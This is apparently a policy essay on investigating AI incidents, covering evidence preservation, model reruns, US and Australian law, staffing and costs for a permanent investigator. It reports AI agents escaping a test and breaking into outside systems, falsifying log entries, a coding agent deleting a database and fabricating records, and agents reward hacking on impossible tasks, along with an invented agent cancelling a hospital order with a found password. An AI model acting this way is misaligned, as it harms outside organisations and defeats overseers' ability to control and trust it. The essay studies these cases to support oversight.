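On 5 July 2026, after agents took over a server that supplied them with software, OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage. The next day it switched to a fresh copy, and METR reports that this wiped the messages agents had left there. METR saw one transcript from before the wipe, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps from the following ten days. On 20 July, as it worked to contain a larger break-in, OpenAI deleted accounts the agents had created and began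 rebuilding the affected systems. These steps were reasonable during an attack, but an outsider needs to know what the company copied before it cleaned up.

When copying files, the investigator calculates a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes work well for model weights and finished logs. They are less useful for a collection of documents that changes every day, because a copy made on Friday may not match what an AI agent read on Tuesday.

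By Friday the developer has also replaced the model. If the developer kept the version that ran on Tuesday, it can still copy it. The wholesaler's logs may contain only a version name, and the supplier may not know which model was involved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a timestamped record that others can verify, showing the version, settings and documents behind a particular action.

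An investigator also has to check what is missing from the copy. Most of the transcripts METR received lacked small parts of the agent's activity, and gave times for the start and end of a run but not for each action. METR estimated the missing times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Timing matters when investigators need to establish whether staff saw a warning before or after the damage.

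In the invented case, the wholesaler's logs show that the agent read on a web page that "urgent buyers may release reserved stock". It then found an old password in an email and reasoned that cancelling the hospital's order would free the gloves. Partial access has let investigators see how the incident happened, but either the web page or last week's update could have caused it.

If the investigator uses AI to read the logs, as METR did at OpenAI, people should still read the most important passages. METR found that its model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

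**Rerunning the model.** To separate the two suspects, the investigator runs the agent 100 times under each of four conditions, using a copy of the supplier's ordering system so that nobody loses any real gloves. These invented results show how often it cancels the order:

| | Model before the update | Model after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Web page without the sentence | 1 | 5 |
| Web page with the sentence | 6 | 40 |

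Neither change does much alone, but together they are dangerous. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility between the steps of an agent's run, and the same method can be applied to these two changes. Adding the sentence to the web page raises the count by 5 with the old model and by 35 with the new one, an average of 20. Updating the model raises it by 4 without the sentence and by 34 with it, an average of 19. The two averages add up to the whole increase of 39, so the web page and the update contributed almost equally.

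Only the developer can be sure of running all four tests. It could also look for training examples that rewarded this behaviour, though such searches give clues more often than proof. The wholesaler could test the effect of the sentence if the developer still offered the right version of the model. The supplier could only experiment with whatever model is on sale now, which might show that such behaviour is possible but not that it explains what happened on Tuesday night.

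**Interviewing staff.** The tests cannot show whether the developer knew about the danger. With full access, the investigator can find a worrying test result and question the engineers about who saw it, what they understood and whom they told. With partial access, the investigator can ask the wholesaler's staff why the agent could read old emails. An outsider mostly has to accept whatever statements the companies choose to make.

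OpenAI reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. An investigator could use logs to establish when the alert went off, but would need to read the team's messages and then interview its members to find out why the advice seemed reasonable.

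It is better to question these people directly than to rely on experts' reports. OpenAI's outside experts were there partly to assist its lawyers, and a company may claim legal professional privilege over such work.

### Why a rerun may not match the original

The results in the table are rates because the same agent may behave differently each time it runs. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally chooses each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token.

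Even then, the model may not give the same output again. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers often process several users' requests in a batch, and that the batch's size can change how they do the calculations. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference that small can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

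In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. They asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

The researchers also found a way to make all 1,000 answers identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem. The first version of the method made the system about 61.5% slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the average slowdown to about 34%. But an investigator can expect to reproduce the original run only if that run also used the method.

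Rerunning a model is useful even when the output doesn't match exactly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which a model with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of its tokens. That should usually be enough for investigators to notice if a company has handed over the wrong model, but too little to recreate a long incident. A 2% difference in 1,000 tokens is 20 tokens, and one changed token in a command can change what an agent does next.

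Identifying the step that caused the outcome is also hard. If an investigator restarts the agent from an early step, the agent makes every later choice again, so a step that had no effect can appear to have caused the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a four-step example in which the first step has no influence on the result and the second has a lot. Restarting from either step lowers the average result by exactly 0.5, because in both cases the agent makes the second choice again.

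Mahale avoids this by repeating the same chance events in the later steps. The useless step then scores zero and the important one still scores −0.5. But in about one run in ten, the important step also scores zero, because its direct effect cancels out its effect on a later step. Investigators need a record of the original random choices to tell whether a step that scores zero is useless or important.

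Shah instead looks for the last step at which a different choice could still have changed the outcome. On Mahale's example, the two methods chose different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are defensible, since Shah's method finds the point of no return and Mahale's finds the choice that made the most difference. Investigators who officially found that a step "caused" an incident would have to say which of these they meant. Shah and Mahale tested their methods on small artificial examples with known answers, so neither method is ready to settle a disputed case on its own.

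### Why a model cannot testify

AI Investigations advises against asking the agent early on why it cancelled the order, and describes a model's answers as "artifacts, not testimony". A model cannot take an oath or be imprisoned for lying. If the investigator asks in the original session, the question becomes part of the evidence and may affect what the agent does next. A new session has no memory of Tuesday night, so the model can only produce a plausible explanation from whatever the investigator shows it, and it may give a different one if asked again.

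The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is more valuable than an explanation it gives afterwards, because nobody had yet asked it to explain itself. But that reasoning can mislead. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Ezell and colleagues cite work at OpenAI which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could teach them to hide it. An investigator should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against the agent's actions and the results of reruns.

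### Records the agent could change

An agent with enough access may be able to alter evidence about itself. AI Investigations describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, wrongly said that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. At OpenAI, METR estimated that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more serious tampering.

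*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, says that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence." The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls, and where records can be added but not changed. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the chain. If the company regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside body, it cannot rewrite the whole chain without detection.

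This protects an entry only after the system has stored it. If the agent falsifies information before it reaches the log, the recorder will preserve the false information. An investigator needs a second source to compare the log with, such as the supplier's server logs in the invented case.

### Rules needed before an incident

Investigators can collect this evidence only if someone decided to keep it before the incident. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Companies have good reasons to limit what they keep, including privacy and the cost of storage. Uncertainty about liability gives them another reason to record less.

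Keeping logs for only 30 days would often be too short. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. It still had the logs, but under a 30-day rule they would have been deleted more than three weeks earlier. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard period that companies extend for investigations and for riskier uses. A sensible law would also require developers to keep logs of their own training and test runs for longer than logs of customers' conversations. A minimum of a year or two seems reasonable, because those runs raise fewer privacy concerns and most of the trouble at OpenAI started in them.

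Developers should also keep every model version that has run as an agent. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so 25,000 of them would need as much space as the 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI was searching in October. Storage is therefore a weak excuse for deleting old versions, though protecting them from theft is harder.

The EU's logging rules will not help investigators for a while. Mahale reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's record-keeping duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, because standards and national authorities were not ready. A person's right to an explanation of certain AI decisions still took effect in August 2026, so for 16 months people can demand explanations from companies that do not yet have to keep the underlying logs. Even once in force,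 the postponed duties would not generally cover a developer's internal tests.

The last rule is a duty to preserve evidence, and aviation has a good model for it. After an accident, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. People may move wreckage to rescue someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, but they must photograph or sketch it first if possible. A developer could likewise cut off a dangerous agent immediately, but would have to copy the affected systems before rebuilding them and record every change it made in the meantime.

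The duty to preserve evidence should begin when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident. If it began only when an investigator's letter arrived, a company that was slow to report could lawfully delete records for weeks. The penalty for destroying logs should also be severe enough that a company is never better off destroying them than handing them over.

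## Whether a permanent AI investigator is feasible

No country has a standing investigative body for AI developers, so judging feasibility means relying on comparable bodies and existing law. Most of the obstacles look manageable. The two hardest are keeping an American investigator independent of the president and getting evidence from a company in another country.

### A legal ground for questioning private companies

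Anti-corruption commissions have strong powers because they investigate the use of public office. Officials exercise power on the public's behalf and accept extra scrutiny when they take the job. An engineer at OpenAI has not accepted that scrutiny, so a law that compels the engineer to answer questions needs a different justification.

Public safety is the most familiar justification for compulsory powers. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board investigate private companies because accidents can kill people who had no say in the risk. AI agents that break into other organisations' systems also endanger outsiders, although the harm so far has been much smaller. Public safety clearly justifies asking why an incident happened, but it is a weaker reason for asking what executives said afterwards, unless the statute treats the company's response as part of the incident.

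A duty to report incidents would fill that gap. Someone would have to check that developers' reports were true and complete, which means asking who knew what and when. But a reportable incident is hard to define. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered. A legislature could avoid this problem by letting the investigator look into any event in which a system acted outside what its developer authorised, and requiring reports only for a narrower set of events.

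Constitutional authority for such a law should be easy to find. The US Congress can regulate interstate commerce. Australia's federal parliament can make laws about foreign, trading and financial corporations, and the High Court read that power broadly in 2006.

Without a dedicated statute, governments tend to borrow powers meant for other purposes. They can then stop a model without telling the public what was wrong with it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security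 finding.

### Records and testimony under the US Constitution

An American investigator could get company records fairly easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand that salt producers report on how they were obeying an earlier order. Under that ruling, an agency needs authority to make the inquiry, and its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant, but it does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

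The Supreme Court added that judges can still examine such demands. A judge would probably reject an order for all 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI was searching in October but uphold an order for the logs of a single test over two months.

Developers might also argue that an event was not an incident and that the investigator therefore had no authority to ask about it. *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) would help the investigator respond, because the Supreme Court let labour officials subpoena company records to find out whether a labour law covered the company.

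Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and staff cannot use their personal privilege to withhold company files. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled that he had to produce them. A Justice Department brief (2019) quotes a court that applied the same rule to limited liability companies.

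The law is less clear for former employees. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether they can use the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid handing over company records, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). This could matter a good deal because AI researchers change jobs often. A law requiring people to keep certain records would reduce the problem. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a fruit wholesaler could not use the privilege to protect sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep.

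Testimony is harder to get because the US Constitution requires derivative use immunity, which Australian commissions generally do not offer. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who later charge a witness must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the compelled answers.

A federal agency also needs the attorney general's approval before it can compel testimony in this way. The Justice Department could therefore withhold approval to protect a prosecution, but also to protect a company with friends in the administration.

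Granting immunity would probably hinder fewer prosecutions in AI incidents than in bribery cases, because many AI incidents involve no crime that anyone would prosecute. An investigator who suspected deliberate concealment should collect the documents first and deposit a dated copy with a court before questioning anyone. Prosecutors could then show what evidence the government had before the questioning began.

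### The president's power to dismiss investigators

The heads of many American agencies used to have some protection from dismissal during their fixed terms. The law let the president dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners, in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and she sued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power from removal. The same day, it upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, but because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI body would lack.

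Someone who only investigates and recommends might seem to exercise no executive power. Alvin Brown, whom Trump dismissed from the NTSB, argued roughly this in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), which called the board's work mainly quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. A federal appeals court opinion posted by Democracy Docket (2025) had suggested that protection from removal might survive only for agencies with purely advisory functions.

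On 31 October 2026 a federal judge dismissed Brown's case. She reasoned that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress therefore cannot shield them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* page.

Another court could treat an AI investigator differently, because the NTSB also decides appeals by pilots and mariners against penalties and a pure investigator would not. But the Supreme Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a subpoena to OpenAI seems to fit that description. An AI investigator might therefore have to give up compulsory powers to keep its members' protection from removal.

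Dismissals can also stop a board from working. In March 2026 Trump dismissed a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, a Republican who called his removal a "political hit job". Fortune (2026) reported that the board then listed three members, the minimum it legally needs to act, though the Senate had just confirmed a fourth.

Congress can still limit a president's influence in some ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation of more officials. The first two could backfire for an investigator, because a president could block a report by dismissing members until too few remained to approve it. A better rule would require a supermajority to close a case or withhold a report, and require staff to publish their factual findings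 by a deadline if the board could not vote.

Congress could instead put the investigator in the legislative branch. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the courts treat Congress's subpoena power as part of its power to legislate, since lawmakers need information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove cannot execute the law, so a congressional investigator could not fine a developer. It could still establish facts, which is its main job. But a hostile majority could cut its budget or refuse to enforce its subpoenas.

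A state could also create the body. *Slaughter* is about the president's control of federal officials, so it would not stop California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, from giving commissioners secure terms of office. But Congress could override the state's law, and the FRONTIER Act might do so. A state or congressional body looks more likely than a new federal agency to stay independent of the president.

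### Trade secrets, model weights and classified work

Other investigators already handle valuable company secrets, though developers will object that an AI investigator could leak theirs. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The NTSB's statute lets it publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after notifying the company and hearing its objections. An AI law could copy this provision almost word for word.

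The more common problem is likely to be that companies label too much information secret. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would let developers redact their safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these categories broad enough to cover almost anything, and recommends giving a regulator the unredacted reports and appointing someone to decide disputes about redactions.

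Model weights need more protection than documents, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The investigator should avoid taking a copy. In US patent cases, a company often shows its source code to the other side's experts on an offline computer in a locked room, with limits on printing. AI investigators could run tests on the developer's computers in a similar way, keep their own record of the results, and check the model's hash to confirm that the company had loaded the right version.

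Classified work is the hardest to accommodate. Some incidents might involve military customers, or intelligence about who exploited a model. Khan says the US government does not yet have usable arrangements, including staff clearances, secure computers and rules for sharing data between agencies, for testing AI models with such material. An investigator would need a small team with security clearances and a secret annex for some reports. It should rarely need either if future cases resemble the Medicare and Hugging Face attacks, which involved a public website and a private company.

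### How many investigations a year

Forlini counts 19 published OpenAI cases from January to mid-October 2026, or about two a month and 24 a year. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If the other four had incidents at the same rate, the total would be about 120 a year.

The figure of 120 is very uncertain. Most of OpenAI's cases came from two bad months, and other developers may have fewer incidents or may not have looked as hard for them.

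Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 past incidents from a public database and found that 357 of them, or 33.68%, had been investigated. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220, the media 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. If the same rates held for 120 incidents, about 40 would be investigated, about 25 of them by government bodies.

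These rates are rough too. A language model classified most of the incidents, and its labels matched human coders' 87% of the time on what had happened and 79% on who had done it. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses unpublicised incidents. Xiao and colleagues also counted newspaper investigations and companies' internal audits, which can be much less thorough than an inquiry with compulsory powers.

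Established investigators give only a small share of cases their fullest treatment. NTSB board members voted on 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency issued in 2025, or 1.3%. At that rate, an AI body would conduct one or two full investigations a year, which seems too few given that a single developer had at least two serious break-ins in one summer.

A realistic plan would be six full investigations and 30 shorter reviews a year. Together they would cover 30% of 120 incidents, close to the share that Xiao and colleagues found. The remaining 84 would go back to the developers, and the body would check their work.

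### Staff and cost

If each full investigation takes eight people one year, including three AI specialists, six investigations would need 48 people. If each shorter review takes two people six weeks, 30 reviews would take 360 person-weeks, enough work for eight full-time staff. Three more could sort the incoming reports. With another 21 managers, lawyers, security officers and support staff, the body would have 80 employees.

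The NTSB's budget request gives a starting point for estimating the cost. It includes $105.5 million for the pay and benefits of 445 staff, or about $237,000 per employee, and $39.5 million for everything else, or about $89,000 per employee.

AI specialists would cost more. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a senior safety job at $555,000 a year plus shares. An allowance of $600,000 per specialist for pay and benefits would nearly match that salary, but not the shares.

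METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the Hugging Face attack. A full investigation would involve reading more records and rerunning the agents many times, so $2 million seems a reasonable guess for the cost of model access.

| Annual cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 30 × $600,000 | $18.0 million |
| Other staff | 50 × $237,000 | $11.9 million |
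| Offices, travel, contracts and equipment | 80 × $89,000 | $7.1 million |
| AI use and computing | 6 × $2 million | $12.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$49.0 million** |

A permanent AI investigator would cost an estimated $50 million or so a year, about a third of the NTSB's budget. That is half of the roughly $100 million a year that, by Khan's reading, a draft House bill implied for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction, since it depends on guesses about how long cases would last and what computing would cost. Each further full investigation would add about $5.7 million.

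Recruitment is a bigger worry than the total cost. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, or about $270,000 with benefits. Paying specialists at that level would save around $10 million a year but might leave many of the 30 posts empty. Khan notes that special hiring rules can speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap. To pay more, Congress would have to exempt these posts from the normal limits. With only 30 posts to fill, better pay, secondments from universities and the appeal of unusual work might be enough.

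### What a country can compel from a foreign developer

Most countries have victims of AI incidents but no frontier developer. After the Medicare breach, an Australian investigator could have compelled evidence from the agency that ran the website and from any OpenAI staff and records in Australia. But most of the evidence about the agent was in the United States.

A country has some legal power over foreign companies that do business there. In 2023 Australia's online safety regulator required Twitter to explain how it dealt with child sexual abuse material, then fined its successor, X Corp, A$610,500 for inadequate answers. X Corp argued that the obligation had ended when Twitter merged into it. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument in October 2024.

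A fine of that size would have little effect on a frontier developer, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Australia would have more influence if it made cooperation with investigators a condition of government contracts. It could also threaten to block a developer's products, but blocking them would hurt Australian users, so developers would believe the threat only after a serious incident.

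Foreign investigators can get only limited help from American law. Under an agreement in force since January 2024, Australian authorities can send orders for data directly to US communications companies, but only for serious crime, and the orders cannot target US persons, including American companies. The agreement would be of little use for obtaining OpenAI's own records about an accident.

US federal courts can also order people to give evidence for a foreign tribunal's proceedings. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court counted the European Commission as a tribunal because it decides competition cases. An investigator that only publishes findings might not count as one, so Australia may need to connect its investigator to a regulator that makes binding decisions.

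Europe might be a more useful partner for now. The European Commission can demand documents from developers that sell their models in the EU. The AI Act also lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, and Australia could seek such an agreement.

### How a joint investigation could work

Aviation has the best model for sharing investigations between countries. Under an international convention, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where companies designed, built or operated the aircraft can each appoint an accredited representative, who joins the investigation with technical advisers from the manufacturers. In May 2025 the NTSB was helping with more than 200 foreign investigations in this role.

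An AI agreement could work much the same way. Australia would lead the inquiry into the Medicare breach. An American representative would obtain OpenAI's logs under US law and arrange interviews. Australia would publish the report, and the United States could attach its objections.

The United States has no AI investigator that could send a representative. Aviation cooperation works because the NTSB can compel evidence in the United States, which an Australian investigator cannot do. Until the United States creates an equivalent body for AI, joint investigations of American developers would depend mainly on the developers' consent or on European legal powers.

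Security rules could also obstruct an investigation. The June order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, including the company's own employees, so it would have denied an Australian investigator access to the models. An agreement would need to exempt named investigators in advance, with clearances that both governments accept.

The partners would also have to agree on who questions a witness first. British regulators once compelled two former traders to testify about the rigging of interest rates. American prosecutors later charged both men, using a witness who had read their British testimony, and a jury convicted them. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out the convictions because the US Constitution's protection against self-incrimination also covers testimony compelled by a foreign government. An Australian examination of an OpenAI executive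 could undermine an American prosecution in the same way, even if Australia had followed its own law.

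## What a permanent AI investigator would add

The clearest public case for an American investigator came in a September 2026 Guardian article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They called for a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, employ people able to examine the systems, and work with outside experts such as METR. It could open a case only after a clear trigger and would have to stick to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that several did not investigate the same event. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the Guardian article at length.

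They argue that no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, though several public bodies did have legal powers over the company. New York's attorney general had served a subpoena on OpenAI for 42 states in June, before the Hugging Face attack, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). In August, Alabama issued its own subpoena over the attack. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. In October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

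OpenAI therefore faced many demands from lawyers, but none of these bodies specialises in working out why an AI agent did something, and none has to publish what it learns. A permanent investigator would add technical staff and a public report, and could spare a company from answering the same question repeatedly.

The proposal's weakest part is the rule confining each investigation to one incident. OpenAI imposed a similar limit on METR, which could not ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. A broader search can uncover other incidents. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, note that the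 models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic searched voluntarily, but a standing investigator could have ordered every frontier developer to do the same.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also praised the aviation model. At a conference on 15 September, he called some accidents "unavoidable with new technology" and named the FAA and the NTSB as examples to copy, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). In July he had cited aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for governing AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His support is welcome, but a company that promises to learn from every accident can still decide what outsiders see, whereas the NTSB can investigate a Boeing aircraft without Boeing's permission.

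When Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told developers to stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission". That argument is stronger against licensing or pauses than against an investigator, which would not approve anything in advance and would start work only after something had gone wrong.

### Could a regulator or an auditor do it?

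Freedman and Hadfield would rather license private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Verifiers would examine the most powerful models continuously, so they might prevent accidents that an investigator could only explain afterwards. They would also create a market for safety expertise outside the AI companies and give insurers a basis for pricing risk. The *Washington Examiner*'s "The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate" adds that nobody yet has tests that can prove a model safe, and that several competing organisations may develop them faster than one government office.

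These are good reasons to have verifiers, which would probably prevent more accidents than an investigator would. But whenever a serious incident happened at a company with a verifier, either the verifier would have missed something or the company would have ignored its advice, and somebody else would have to find out which. Regulators' failures also need an outside investigator. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision put the FAA's failures first, and the FAA would be very unlikely to write such a report about itself.

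Reporting laws do not fill the gap either. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

### Would the findings come too late?

Even the year that the NTSB took to investigate the Washington collision is long compared with the life of an AI model. Jackson and Ford (2026) observed in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already imminent when METR and OpenAI published their reports in late August. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the model behind most of the attack. A report in July 2027 might explain a system that nobody had used for a year.

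However, the causes of an incident can outlast the model. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for this, which can reinforce the habit, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that trained its next model the same way could get the same result. The test was also flawed because some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had those tasks. Other developers might have impossible tasks in their own tests and would benefit from knowing about the danger within weeks.

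This makes early findings essential. An AI investigator could publish the basic facts after a month, then take longer over questions of responsibility.

### Would companies stop volunteering information?

A pilot writing for CircleID describes reporting his own mistake to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. He did so because the report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, because the system protected his identity, and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. If every report had led to a subpoena, he would presumably have kept quiet, and AI companies might do the same if their disclosures led to subpoenas. OpenAI published its cases under a voluntary policy, and Anthropic could have said nothing about the three break-ins it found.

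But aviation and nuclear power each use both mandatory and voluntary reporting, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries. In aviation, the confidential scheme is for small errors that would otherwise go unreported, while crashes go to the NTSB even if the people involved don't want to discuss them. AI incident reporting could work similarly, with a confidential channel for engineers and a legal duty on their employers to report serious incidents.

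The amount of voluntary disclosure at risk is also smaller than it looks. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Outsiders discovered the posts on the German wiki, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping either incident quiet for long.

The more serious danger is that companies would stop searching their old logs to avoid finding incidents they have to report. The law could reduce this risk by requiring regular searches and by treating a company that finds and reports its own incident much more leniently than one that waits for a victim to complain.

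### Could a hostile government misuse it?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this objection is serious. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Critics saw this as punishment for disagreeing. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

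The government says the danger was real, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reports that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

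A government in such a dispute could use an investigator to search the company's internal messages for something embarrassing. It could also open an investigation just before a share sale or a contract decision. Even an honest investigation can start with a conclusion. In the press release announcing the subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" before it had answered.

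On the other hand, the Pentagon acted against Anthropic without any investigator, and the Commerce Department's June order took two of the company's models away from every user. A body that can only ask questions and publish answers would add little to what a vindictive government can already do. It might help a company with nothing to hide, because a public report would have to set out evidence, which the June order did not do.

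The law could still make abuse harder. It could require a defined incident before an investigation opens, forbid the investigator to pass company documents to officials who award contracts, and let the company publish its reply alongside the report. In the United States, these rules would be much less effective if the president could dismiss the people applying them, which is another reason to put the body under Congress or a state.

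### Would a weak body give false comfort?

A new agency without real power might be worse than none if lawmakers thought they had dealt with the problem and did nothing more. Companies may also be able to ignore it. On 28 September 2026, the New York City Council subpoenaed Elon Musk and the AI unit of his company SpaceX to testify about AI safety. SpaceX sent nobody to the hearing on 5 October, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all sent people.

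*SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to appear on 16 October after the New York City Council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, a threat the Cyber Safety Review Board could not have made. The council has far less power than a federal agency, yet it got its witness with a delay of less than two weeks.

Lawmakers should therefore give the body, at a minimum, subpoenas that a court will enforce quickly, the power to order companies to preserve evidence, the right to publish without the company's approval, and enough technical staff to understand the evidence it receives. Without these, lawmakers would do better to spend the money on an existing agency. The body should also publish a list of the incidents it did not investigate and the evidence it could not get, as METR did at Anthropic, so that nobody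 takes a lack of findings as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### The Hugging Face case under three designs

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 the United States already had one of three bodies, each with subpoena power and enough staff: a misconduct commission like those in Australia, an accident investigator like the NTSB, or a unit inside a regulator that could inspect the company, order it to stop a test and fine it. Suppose too that developers had to report any loss of control over their agents within 72 hours.

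The table shows what each body could plausibly have obtained.

| Dates in 2026 | Misconduct commission | Accident investigator | Unit inside a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 July: OpenAI staff notice odd activity in late May and on 27 June; a server fails on 5 July | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6–12 July: agents attack Hugging Face on the 11th | Nothing to suspect yet | A report of the server failure by the 8th, if OpenAI recognises it as loss of control | The same report, and a chance to stop the tests |
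| 13–19 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in on the 16th | Perhaps a complaint | Hugging Face's logs; an order to all developers to save records | Answers from developers about whether the agents are theirs |
| 20–26 July: OpenAI says the agents are its own | An order to save staff messages | Copies of affected systems and of the main model | The same copies, and control over when OpenAI resumes testing |
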